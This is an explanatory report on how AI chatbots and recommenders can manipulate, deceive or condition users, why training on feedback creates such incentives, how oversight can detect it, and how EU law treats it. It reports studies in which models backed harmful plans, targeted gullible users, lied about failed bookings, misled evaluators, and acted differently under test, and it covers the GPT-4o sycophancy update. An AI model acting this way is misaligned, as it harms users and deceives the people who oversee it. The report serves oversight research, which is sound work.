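# Manipulation, deception and conditioning by AI systems: what oversight is meant to prevent and how detection can be tested

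## What counts as manipulation, deception or conditioning by an AI system?

AI systems that converse with people influence them all the time. People change their diet, choose a pension plan or drop a complaint based on text from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Any attempt to change what a person believes or does is *persuasion*, and much of it is harmless or welcome. The worry is about influence that bypasses a person's reasoning (usually called manipulation), causes false beliefs (deception), or trains habits that serve the system or the company behind it (conditioning).

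Manipulation, deception and conditioning all predate computers, but El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that chatbots carry a risk of their own. A chatbot can adjust its approach to each of the user's answers. Over a long exchange, its influence can build up in steps too small to notice, and there are too many conversations for people to review most of them.

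### One cancellation, told four ways

Suppose a woman pays monthly for a fitness app. She clicks the cancel button, which opens a chatbot, and types that she wants to end her subscription. In the simplest version, the chatbot replies that a yearly plan would cost her a third less, that cancelling deletes her training records after thirty days, and that she can finish by typing "confirm". All of this is true and relevant to her choice, and she is free to check it or ignore it. This is *rational persuasion*, which uses reasons and evidence that the person can weigh.

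In a changed version of the reply, the chatbot reminds her of the eleven months they have "worked together", asks whether she is really going to give up on herself again, and adds that her children will notice. The reply contains no false claim about the subscription and no reason to keep paying for it. If she stays, it is because she feels ashamed. *Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason about a choice. The appeal to guilt is one of many *manipulative cues*, or recognisable tactics in a reply, that researchers have catalogued.

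In a third version, the chatbot tells her that the contract requires three months' notice and that leaving early costs £40. Neither the notice period nor the fee exists. She compares the fee with the remaining payments and stays, reasoning soundly from false information. *Deception* means systematically causing false beliefs in someone as a means to some outcome. A single mistake about a fee doesn't meet this definition, but inventing fees whenever customers try to leave does, because it is a pattern that serves a purpose. True statements can also deceive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and recites true reports of recent crashes.

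The last version has no single reply worth remarking on. For months the chatbot is warm on the days she trains. It offers her a free week each time she opens the cancellation page and then backs out, and on the days she mentions leaving its answers turn slow and curt. By spring she no longer opens that page, and she checks the app each morning before she has thought about whether she wants to exercise. *Conditioning* is changing a person's habits by making rewards or penalties depend on what the person does, over repeated interactions. (Engineers train models with rewards too, but the habits at issue in conditioning are the person's.)

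Less has been written about conditioning than about manipulation or deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) mentions it only in passing, alongside hypnosis and subliminal advertising, as a standard example of influence that bypasses deliberation. The entry warns that popular accounts wildly exaggerate how well such methods work. That caution is fair for any one session, but conditioning gets its force from repetition. Recommender systems, which pick the next post or video, show this more clearly than chatbots do. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender cannot addict anyone in a single step, but a capable system that optimises over many steps could shift a user gradually. Conditioning can also be innocent, as when a language learner asks an app to reward her daily practice. In the fitness case, by contrast, the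 rewards follow the company's interest, the user never agreed to them, and after a while she has stopped making the decision at all.

Whether deception counts as a kind of manipulation depends partly on how the terms are defined. El-Sayed et al. and Carroll et al. both treat deception as the kind of manipulation that works through false belief. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, separates the two, defines deception narrowly as intentionally convincing someone of a falsehood, and holds that it is normally worse than manipulation. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2024), in *Regulating AI*, adopt Cohen's distinction, in which manipulation distorts the form of a judgement and deception corrupts its content. Separating the two is more useful for detection, because a reviewer can check an invented fee against a price list but has no similar reference for identifying a guilt trip.

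### Argument, nudge and threat

Manipulation is easy to distinguish from rational persuasion in theory but harder to distinguish in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while also shaming the client's body. They add that persuasion is rational only if the person can follow the reasons given. An AI system that answered "I'd like to cancel" with four screens of accurate contract law would fail this condition. An appeal to emotion is not necessarily manipulative. Most smokers learn nothing new from graphic pictures of smokers' lungs, yet few people would call the pictures manipulative, because the fear they arouse is proportionate to the danger.

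*Nudging* changes how options are presented without removing any of them or changing what they cost. The chatbot might show "keep my plan" as a large green button and "cancel" as grey text beneath it. People have long disagreed about whether this is manipulation. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told that 90% survive than when told that 10% die, and defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to phrase the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the door. The test seems to be whether the layout was chosen to help the person decide well or to get a particular decision from her. Subscriptions that take one click to start and nine screens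 to end, which Carroll and colleagues list among deceptive designs, fail this test, though people usually build them by hand, without an AI system having to learn them.

*Coercion* leaves a person only one acceptable option. If the chatbot threatened to publish her weight records unless she stayed, she would stay even if she reasoned flawlessly. Several philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls between argument and threat. In their example, a patient learns that the doctor will be upset if he refuses a drug. He can refuse, but doing so is awkward, so he takes the drug without being convinced that he needs it. The guilt trip in the fitness app is the same kind of pressure.

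### Four properties, none of them enough

Carroll and colleagues set out to characterise manipulation that no designer intended, and found that existing definitions draw on four properties.

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, a graph that connects the system's decisions, the relevant features of the world and the quantity that training maximises. If a path runs from the decision to that quantity through the person's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state. For the fitness chatbot the path might run from the reply, through the customer's resolve, to whether she is still paying next month.
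- **Intent.** A system has intent, in their sense, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This makes no claim about consciousness. One possible test is to change the situation and watch what happens: if guilt stops working on a customer and the chatbot switches to flattery, planning becomes a better explanation than accident.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Asking her is a poor measure. She may be mistaken about how the system works, and the question itself invites a yes.
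- **Harm.** On one account that they cite, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. That requires a picture of the world without the action, and for a recommender nobody agrees what that world is: random posts, a competitor's product, or no platform at all.

Incentive, planned influence, covertness and harm are each insufficient on their own to establish manipulation. A system may not act on an incentive because it had too little data or training to find the rewarded behaviour. A program that teaches fractions can plan the order of its exercises to change what a pupil believes, without manipulating the pupil. Hardly anyone knows how a film recommender chooses its list, but recommending films that the viewer will like is not manipulation. Honest argument can also lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded by good evidence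 to cook a child a nutritious meal, when neither party knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

Manipulation does not have to be covert, either. The woman who reads that her children will notice if she quits knows what the chatbot is pressing her to do. People call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulation even though they are hard to miss. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is a likely prerequisite, because someone who knows of the influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. The guilt trip fits neither category, because the woman has not assented in any meaningful sense and still has more than one acceptable option, so she has not been coerced. Some philosophers defend the requirement by arguing that the manipulator's real intention stays hidden, but a teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing. *Interpersonal Manipulation* lists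 the hidden-influence account among those that counterexamples have seriously weakened. A detector built to look for concealment would therefore miss open pressure.

A definition also has to specify whether intent is required. Consider software that tries thousands of versions of a cancellation page and keeps whichever retains the most customers. It may well settle on wording that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. A definition that requires intent would exclude this software, while one that doesn't risks counting one-off accidents. Some philosophers locate the fault in the system's or its designer's lack of care about how the influence works. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs by their likely effect on a person's decision-making, regardless of what the system intended. This definition is more workable for oversight because, as Carroll and colleagues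 report, there is no agreed way to measure intent in a machine.

### Deception without beliefs

The same difficulty is sharper for deception, because a deceiver ordinarily knows the truth and wants someone else to miss it, and philosophers may argue for a long time about whether a language model knows or wants anything. In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues (2023) define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. This definition requires a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to produce false beliefs, and an explanation of that pattern in terms of some result other than accuracy, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. An observer can look for both without settling what goes on in a machine's mind. They chose this approach because false beliefs do the same damage whether or not the system has any beliefs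 of its own.

The definition covers cases that a search for lies would miss. In a text-based murder game, language models playing the killer often made remarks such as "It's so sad to see that Billy has died." The remark is not false, but players who had not witnessed the murder identified the killer less often when such remarks were made. Park and colleagues infer deception from that effect.

The definition does not distinguish a system that represents the truth but states something else from one that has no better information to give. Park and colleagues count a model as deceptive if it repeats common misconceptions from its training text, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. They also count *sycophancy*, which is telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and *strategic deception*, which a system chooses because of its expected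 effect on what the target believes. These faults need different fixes. Suppose again that the fitness chatbot invents a £40 fee. It may have misread a policy document. Training may have favoured replies that kept customers, including replies about invented fees, without the model representing the fee as false. Or the model may have inferred that this customer will stay if she believes the fee is real. Park's definition separates the first case from the other two but does not separate those two from each other.

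Other definitions draw the line differently. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly with all the relevant information and enough time to think, and manipulative if it leads them away from what they would choose under those conditions. This definition covers the misleading truth about plane crashes. It also seems to cover the honest mistake, because it applies regardless of why the statement was made; Tarsney wants AI output to meet stricter standards than people apply to each other. Thormann (2026), in a conference talk, moves back towards the older idea and proposes generalised versions of belief and desire, minimal enough to ascribe to a language model without much controversy, arguing that definitions based on them better fit ordinary intuitions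 about deception. This would again separate deception from honest mistakes, but somebody would then have to find evidence of such states, and a transcript alone may not provide it.

### The attempt and its result

Manipulation, however defined, can cause two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the wrong done by the manipulative attempt itself, whether or not it works. *Outcome harm* is the damage done when the attempt changes a person's beliefs or actions to their detriment. If the woman reads the line about her children and cancels anyway, she has suffered only process harm. Bad outcomes can also occur without manipulation, as when the honest offer of a yearly plan tempts her into a payment she cannot afford. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend attention to process partly because outcomes depend so heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already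 underweight. A developer cannot know in advance which of them will read it, but can find manipulative cues in the text itself.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a proxy for each harm. It uses *propensity*, how often a system uses manipulative tactics, as a proxy for process harm, and *efficacy*, how much people's beliefs or actions change after the interaction, as a proxy for outcome harm. The study tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds or their behaviour. A model that rarely manipulates may therefore still do so effectively, while one that manipulates often may have little effect. Both proxies are imprecise. For example, a participant may change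 her mind because of a good argument in the same conversation, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their second measure *persuasive* rather than "manipulative" efficacy.

Philosophers disagree about whether attempting to manipulate someone is wrong in itself. The common view is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to run her life by her own judgement. This explains why manipulating people for their own good still seems to need an excuse, which harm alone cannot explain. Sarah Buss replies that victims of manipulation still make their own choices, and that autonomous people would not reject all such influence, since it is common in courtship. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Defenders of the autonomy view can answer that false beliefs and pressure make people worse at achieving the ends they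 have chosen, which reduces their autonomy even if the choice remains theirs. Both sides would probably object to a company that shames customers into paying, but they disagree about a guilt trip that benefits its target, such as one that keeps someone exercising when she was about to break her resolution to do so.

### Whom the system influences, and who can see it

The target can be someone other than the user. In a test before its release in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It obtained help from a human worker, a third party to the task, by claiming to be a person with impaired vision. The target can also be whoever evaluates the system. Park and colleagues recount an experiment in simulated evolution in which the researcher removed any digital organism that reproduced too fast under test. The survivors reproduced slowly during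 the test and quickly outside it. Language models learn in part from people who rate their answers, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that an authoritative tone may win raters' approval for wrong answers. Influence on evaluators makes the problem harder than ordinary consumer protection, because the people influenced may be the ones whose job is to notice it.

An *oversight mechanism* is any arrangement that examines a system's behaviour and can lead to correction. The main kinds differ in the evidence they receive, which may be a single reply, a whole conversation, a record of months of use, or the model's internals (the numbers the network computes while producing its answer).

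| Mechanism | Single replies | Whole conversations | Months of use | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Yes | Yes, with simulated users or paid participants | Hardly ever | Yes, if the developer runs them |
| Automated monitors | Yes | Yes, if they keep the context | Only if the operator links the logs of one account | Yes, if the operator also runs the model |
| Human review | A sample | A smaller sample | Rarely, and only from stored logs | No, without special tools |
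| Outside audits | Yes | Yes | If the company hands over data | If the company grants access |
| Regulators | Through complaints and records | Through complaints and records | Through records that they can demand | Rarely |

Most of the conditional entries depend on access. Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely let outsiders study deployed recommender systems, since the findings might embarrass them. They add that when Twitter published parts of its recommendation code, it withheld the model's weights, the component most important for auditing manipulation. Park and colleagues want the law to require automatic logs of a system's outputs, active monitoring for deception, and incident reports to regulators.

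The four versions of the cancellation show up in different kinds of evidence. The guilt trip is visible in a single reply. So is the invented fee, if the reviewer knows the real terms, but showing that the chatbot regularly invents fees takes many conversations, and learning whether the model represented the fee as false may require examining its internals. The conditioning is visible only across months of chats, because a reviewer who read any one day's chats would see a friendly coach or, at worst, one who was a little short with the woman.

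## Why would a system do this if nobody told it to?

The fitness company's chatbot can learn to shame customers, or to turn cold when they mention leaving, without anyone at the company deciding that it should. This can happen whenever engineers train the system on a measure of how people respond, such as clicks, renewals or thumbs-up ratings, and some ways of changing people raise that measure. Training favours whatever scored well, and a response can score equally well by giving a better answer or by making the customer more pliable.

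### A taste worth changing

A hypothetical news app shows its user one item per round and counts clicks. She clicks a news item with probability 0.5 and an item meant to provoke outrage with probability 0.4. News doesn't change her tastes, but each outrage item she sees raises her chance of clicking the next one by 0.1, up to a ceiling of 0.9. Over ten rounds, showing only news produces 10 × 0.5 = 5 expected clicks. Showing only outrage produces 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + (5 × 0.9) = 7.5.

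A system that maximizes only the next click shows news, because news gets 0.5 clicks and outrage gets 0.4. The comparison is the same in every later round, so the system never shifts her taste. A system that plans for all ten rounds shows outrage, even though it gets fewer clicks at first. Outrage is behind after two rounds (0.9 clicks in total against 1.0), level after three and ahead from the fourth. The objective doesn't mention her taste, but changing it produces more clicks over the ten rounds.

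*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for a person with two possible states of mind, where the system can move her from one to the other but not back. If the system can get a higher average reward after the move than without it, and it maximises her reactions as they come, it has an incentive to move her, provided it plans far enough ahead. In the news app, the average is 0.9 clicks a round after the move and at most 0.5 without it.

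Shortening the planning horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but erodes the user's trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. According to the same paper, this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. A system with a short horizon can also cause the shift by accident. Suppose the next-click recommender occasionally shows a random item to update its estimates. After two random outrage items, the user clicks outrage with probability 0.6, and the next-click rule now selects outrage over news.

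### How selection does the planning

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would improve a system's score but the system learns as if the behaviour would not help. The ten-round gain from outrage is hidden from the next-click recommender in this sense. They found that changing the training procedure can reveal such an incentive to the system even when the scoring method stays the same. The procedure they studied most, population-based training, runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth and slightly varies all the learners' settings.

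Suppose the news company runs twenty next-click recommenders this way, each with its own group of users, and one happens to show a lot of outrage early on. By the tenth round, its users click at a rate of 0.9 and the others' users at 0.5, so the company copies that recommender. Choosing by results has the same effect as planning would, even though none of the recommenders planned anything.

Krueger and colleagues tested the idea in a small game that a learner plays against its own past choices. A learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round, so one that maximizes only its current score should never cooperate. Ordinary learners almost never did, but learners under population-based training often did, especially when the population was large and copying was frequent. Learners using Q-learning, a standard method, also cooperated in some runs without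 any copying. A learner that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the round before, and Q-learning wrongly attributed the reward from the earlier choice to the current one.

In their simulated news recommender, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner and also shifted users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built this drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection increased it. They tried rotating learners among different groups of users, so that no learner would benefit from users it had changed itself, which worked in the game but not in the recommender.

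Those experiments did not cover plain retraining on fresh data, which can bring the incentive back in another way. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that once a system has changed someone's preferences, she may sincerely report that she likes the result. If a news recommender were retrained after showing a user five outrage items, the new data would come from someone who clicks outrage with probability 0.9, and the recommender would choose items accordingly. A company that keeps whichever version users respond to best is also selecting by results, even if every version is short-sighted.

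### Reading the incentive off a diagram

The causal influence diagrams mentioned earlier make it possible to look for such an incentive before building a system. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive* by imagining that an optimal policy acts exactly as before but has a different effect on one variable, such as the user's taste. If that difference would change the expected score for every optimal policy, the system has an incentive to control the variable.

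In the news app example, the best ten-round plan shows only outrage items and gets 7.5 clicks. If the user's taste were instead fixed at 0.4, the level it would have if she were shown only news, the same ten outrage items would get 4 clicks. The other 3.5 clicks come from changing her taste.

Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram contains a path from the decision through the variable to the score. For the ten-round planner, this path runs from the items shown through the user's taste to her clicks. The next-click system has no such path, because her taste changes only after the click being scored. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) applies this analysis to media feeds by examining whether the system has both the ability and a motive to shift users' opinions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes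 a simulation in which a Q-learning recommender had both. It learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that later ones could cater to their polarised tastes more reliably.

Everitt and colleagues suggest cutting the path by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the original user, instead of the clicks that actually arrive. With that reward, ten outrage items are worth 4, so the system shows news. But the prediction model must describe the user as she was before her taste changed, or the changed taste will affect the reward again through the training data. The diagrams also have limits as a tool for oversight, because whoever draws one must already know what causes what, and a path shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is.

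Optimizing for the user's original preferences has a drawback too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose reward model captures a client's preferences at the outset. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot keeps encouraging them, even if he would later have questioned them himself. They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and found that each either permits undesirable influence or risks forbidding nearly everything, including help the person would welcome.

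### Training on thumbs-up

A language model can change a person in more ways than a system that only chooses between two kinds of item. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, to earn thumbs-up ratings. Repeatedly deploying the model to real people would have been expensive and, for conversations about addiction, ethically doubtful, so other language models played the users. After each round, the researchers used these simulated users' ratings to select the best- and worst-received conversations, then trained the model to make replies like the well-received ones more likely. They repeated this cycle until ratings stopped rising.

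The conversations started from 128,000 situations in four kinds of use. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to back users who wanted to do something harmful, because they rewarded replies that did so. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024), a talk on the experiments, describes a simulated user who was thinking of stealing money for lottery tickets. The trained model told her she was only borrowing against her future winnings. The model also learned to agree with extreme views in political chats, and to leave out the drawbacks when users were unsure whether to try something risky. As a booking assistant, it learned to claim the booking had gone through when its tool had failed, because users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool. These habits appeared within a few cycles, and larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed similar ones.

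Not every real user of a therapy chatbot would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model still learned to encourage harm with those users, while treating the other 98% normally. Susceptible users give higher ratings when the model backs a self-destructive plan and other users give lower ones, so a model earns the highest total rating if it can tell the two groups apart. The model did this using background descriptions, which implied that some users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that others were independent. The result held when the descriptions no longer called the susceptible users gullible.

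This kind of targeting is hard to detect from average scores. Even models trained on users who were all susceptible often scored about the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference.

The researchers then tried two mitigations.

- **Safety training alongside the ratings.** They mixed standard safety examples into each cycle, up to 75% of the data. The harmful behaviour in therapy chats barely fell, but the model did better on the public tests, so it looked safer than it was.
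- **A judge that filters the training data.** Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before they could serve as good examples. This often helped, though none of the four versions was clearly best. In therapy and political chats the judge removed most of the openly harmful examples, and the model still learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that were left.

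In response to the judge, the booking assistant stopped lying about completed bookings and began to talk users out of booking, a shift that matters for any detector used during training. When one simulated user wanted tickets for an international film festival, the assistant said that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before deciding. A customer eventually discovers a false booking, but may never recognise that remark as a way of avoiding a bad rating. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole because removing one form of manipulation leaves room for a subtler one as long as the ratings still reward manipulation.

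Williams and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user, nearly always on the grounds that this was for the user's own good. Carroll quotes a case in which the model planned to leave out the negative consequences of a user's drug habit and emphasize the benefits. Openly harmful motives were rare. The model sometimes misread the situation to make its justification fit. It reasoned in these ways even though its training had not used written reasoning. Williams and colleagues also rewarded the model over as many as ten turns and saw no clear increase in harm, but training at that length was unstable. The experiments therefore don't show whether a chatbot would learn to condition someone over months.

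Later work found the same pattern with other rewards. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Deceptive marketing rose by 14.0% alongside a 6.3% rise in sales. Disinformation rose by 22.3% alongside a 4.9% gain in vote share, and by 188.6% alongside a 7.5% rise in social media engagement. Because these audiences were also simulated, the study extends the finding to new settings but does not test it on people.

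### Training on evaluators' approval

Companies also train models on the judgement of people hired to rate answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters score or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters miss certain mistakes, the language model may learn to make mistakes of that kind.

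Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer and its supporting argument against a long passage. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The reading model was trained once on ratings collected for that task and once on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

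| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups while the answers hardly became more correct. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' output, so Wen and colleagues ruled out lazier checking as the reason for the higher approval. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the students' tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people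 far less often.

These numbers are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original code. The training set-up had cut the reading passages so short that around 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. A model can't learn to answer correctly from such examples, so persuasion is nearly all that is left to learn. When Chandna and colleagues fixed the bugs and re-ran the version with general preferences on a newer base model, training appeared to make the answers much more accurate, and they found no sign that the model was learning to mislead.

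*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* reports a re-run of only that one set-up and describes its own evidence as "not comprehensive". Carroll also co-authored the user-feedback experiments, so the criticism doesn't come from someone who dismisses the general worry. The middle row of the table no longer supports the claim, and the results in the other two need a clean repetition before anyone relies on them. The narrower claim that remains is that a model may learn to earn approval by seeming right if it can't earn it by being right. It is still unknown whether ordinary RLHF often puts models in that position.

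### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case outside a laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

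OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that user ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

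The tests before release missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those that governed release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, though their concern was mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI relied on the positive results instead. The user trial could hardly have corrected the training signal, because both measured whether people liked the replies. A company that releases whichever version users prefer is making the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues warned about.

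OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Afterwards the company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release.

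This is the company's own account, written within days, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. Research on sycophancy has a similar gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and often unable to separate the effects of a biased reward from those of the training algorithm. The paper traces how raters' preference for agreement shapes the learned reward, which then makes the model more agreeable. It proposes a correction that stops agreement from rising during training while changing the model as little as possible.

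### When somebody did tell it to

A system can also manipulate because someone instructs it to. The fitness company could write "make customers feel guilty about leaving" into the chatbot's standing instructions, or a user could ask a model for a message that will frighten a relative into lending money. Some experiments instruct a model to manipulate people in order to measure the effect on them. The resulting text may look just like text from a model that picked up the tactic in training, but it has a different cause and needs a different remedy.

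An instruction leaves a record, and an investigator can remove it to see whether the behaviour stops, which isn't possible with a habit learned from ratings. Such a habit may even persist despite an instruction to the contrary. El and Zou's models became more deceptive although they were instructed to stay truthful. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because a company that rewards its chatbot for renewals chose that measure but didn't order the chatbot to shame anyone.

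The difference may extend to a model's internals. Wen and colleagues tested a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, on two models. Other researchers had deliberately trained the first to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared, and an earlier study had reported near-perfect detection of its flawed programs. The second was Wen and colleagues' own programming model, which nobody had trained to mislead, and on it the probe did little better than guessing. The doubts about their set-up apply here too, but the result is a reason not to assume that a detector that works on deliberately trained faults will also find those that arise from ordinary training.

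### Do simulated users exaggerate the effect?

The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments came with written character sketches, which are much easier to interpret than the hints real people drop in conversation. They also rewarded bad advice more dependably than real people might. In the chats about risky choices, simulated users who took the harmful option then had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly, which the researchers call unrealistic. Williams and colleagues cited Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people can be gamed too, but that support is now weaker.

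The argument needs only a few users who reward the wrong thing, and data from real conversations make this plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined chats that carried a moderate or severe risk of disempowering the user, which roughly means distorting what the person believes, values or does. In every risk category it examined, these chats received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average chat. Training on those ratings would reward at least some replies like those the simulation rewarded. The booking example doesn't depend on gullible users, because users can't mark down a lie they have no way of seeing.

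*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports on a live trial of models trained to attract "Love" reactions from real users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The more weight training gave to these reactions, the more of them the model received, and the version trained with the most weight on them began ending conversations unnecessarily. This is gaming the reward, but it is much less serious than encouraging theft. The researchers compared replies by hand, which could easily miss behaviour confined to one user in fifty.

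The objection is strongest against the size of the effect, because the rates in the simulations are not reliable forecasts for a commercial chatbot. It is weaker against the mechanism, because real people preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o in OpenAI's trial.

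## What do laws and developers' rules try to prevent?

Whether the fitness company breaks the law when its chatbot shames a customer depends on where she lives, how old she is and how much harm follows. The European Union bans manipulative AI systems only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Newer laws in the United States and China cover specific tactics used by companion chatbots, which are programs that keep up a relationship with the user. The American laws don't require proof of harm. Companies that develop language models also set rules for themselves, some about models' capabilities and others about their behavior.

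### The European ban, element by element

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, bans certain practices outright, and manipulation is the first on its list. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaches them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which it approved in draft on 4 February, explain how the EU's executive interprets the bans, but they do not bind the courts.

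*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, sets out what counts as a breach of Article 5(1)(a). Somebody must sell, supply or use an AI system that employs a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely. The guidelines add that there must be a plausible causal link from the technique through the changed behaviour to the harm. The ban applies only if all these conditions are met.

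Suppose the fitness app also has customers in Ireland, where it costs €15 a month. One of them tries to cancel, reads a message saying her children will notice if she gives up on herself again, and keeps paying for another year.

The remark probably counts as a manipulative technique. The Act does not define the term, but the guidelines describe techniques that exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make a person easier to influence. The remark can count even though the customer sees what the chatbot is doing, because the Act's preamble extends the ban to techniques that people notice but cannot resist. (Subliminal techniques are those people do not notice, such as words flashed too briefly to read.) An invented cancellation fee would be a deceptive technique, but the guidelines exempt misleading output that results from hallucination, a model's tendency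 to make things up, if the provider has warned users that this can happen.

The law can apply even if nobody at the company wanted the chatbot to shame people. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and the final text added those that have that effect without being intended to. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the guidelines similarly, saying that the system has to use the technique but no human has to intend the deception.

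A technique counts as distortion only if it appreciably impairs the customer's ability to make an informed decision and leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. The guidelines borrow from EU consumer law, under which a practice is unfair if it is likely to sway the average consumer, even if it swayed no one. The average consumer is a poor standard for judging a chatbot that adapts to each person, since a remark about children that might sway a parent has no effect on a customer without children.

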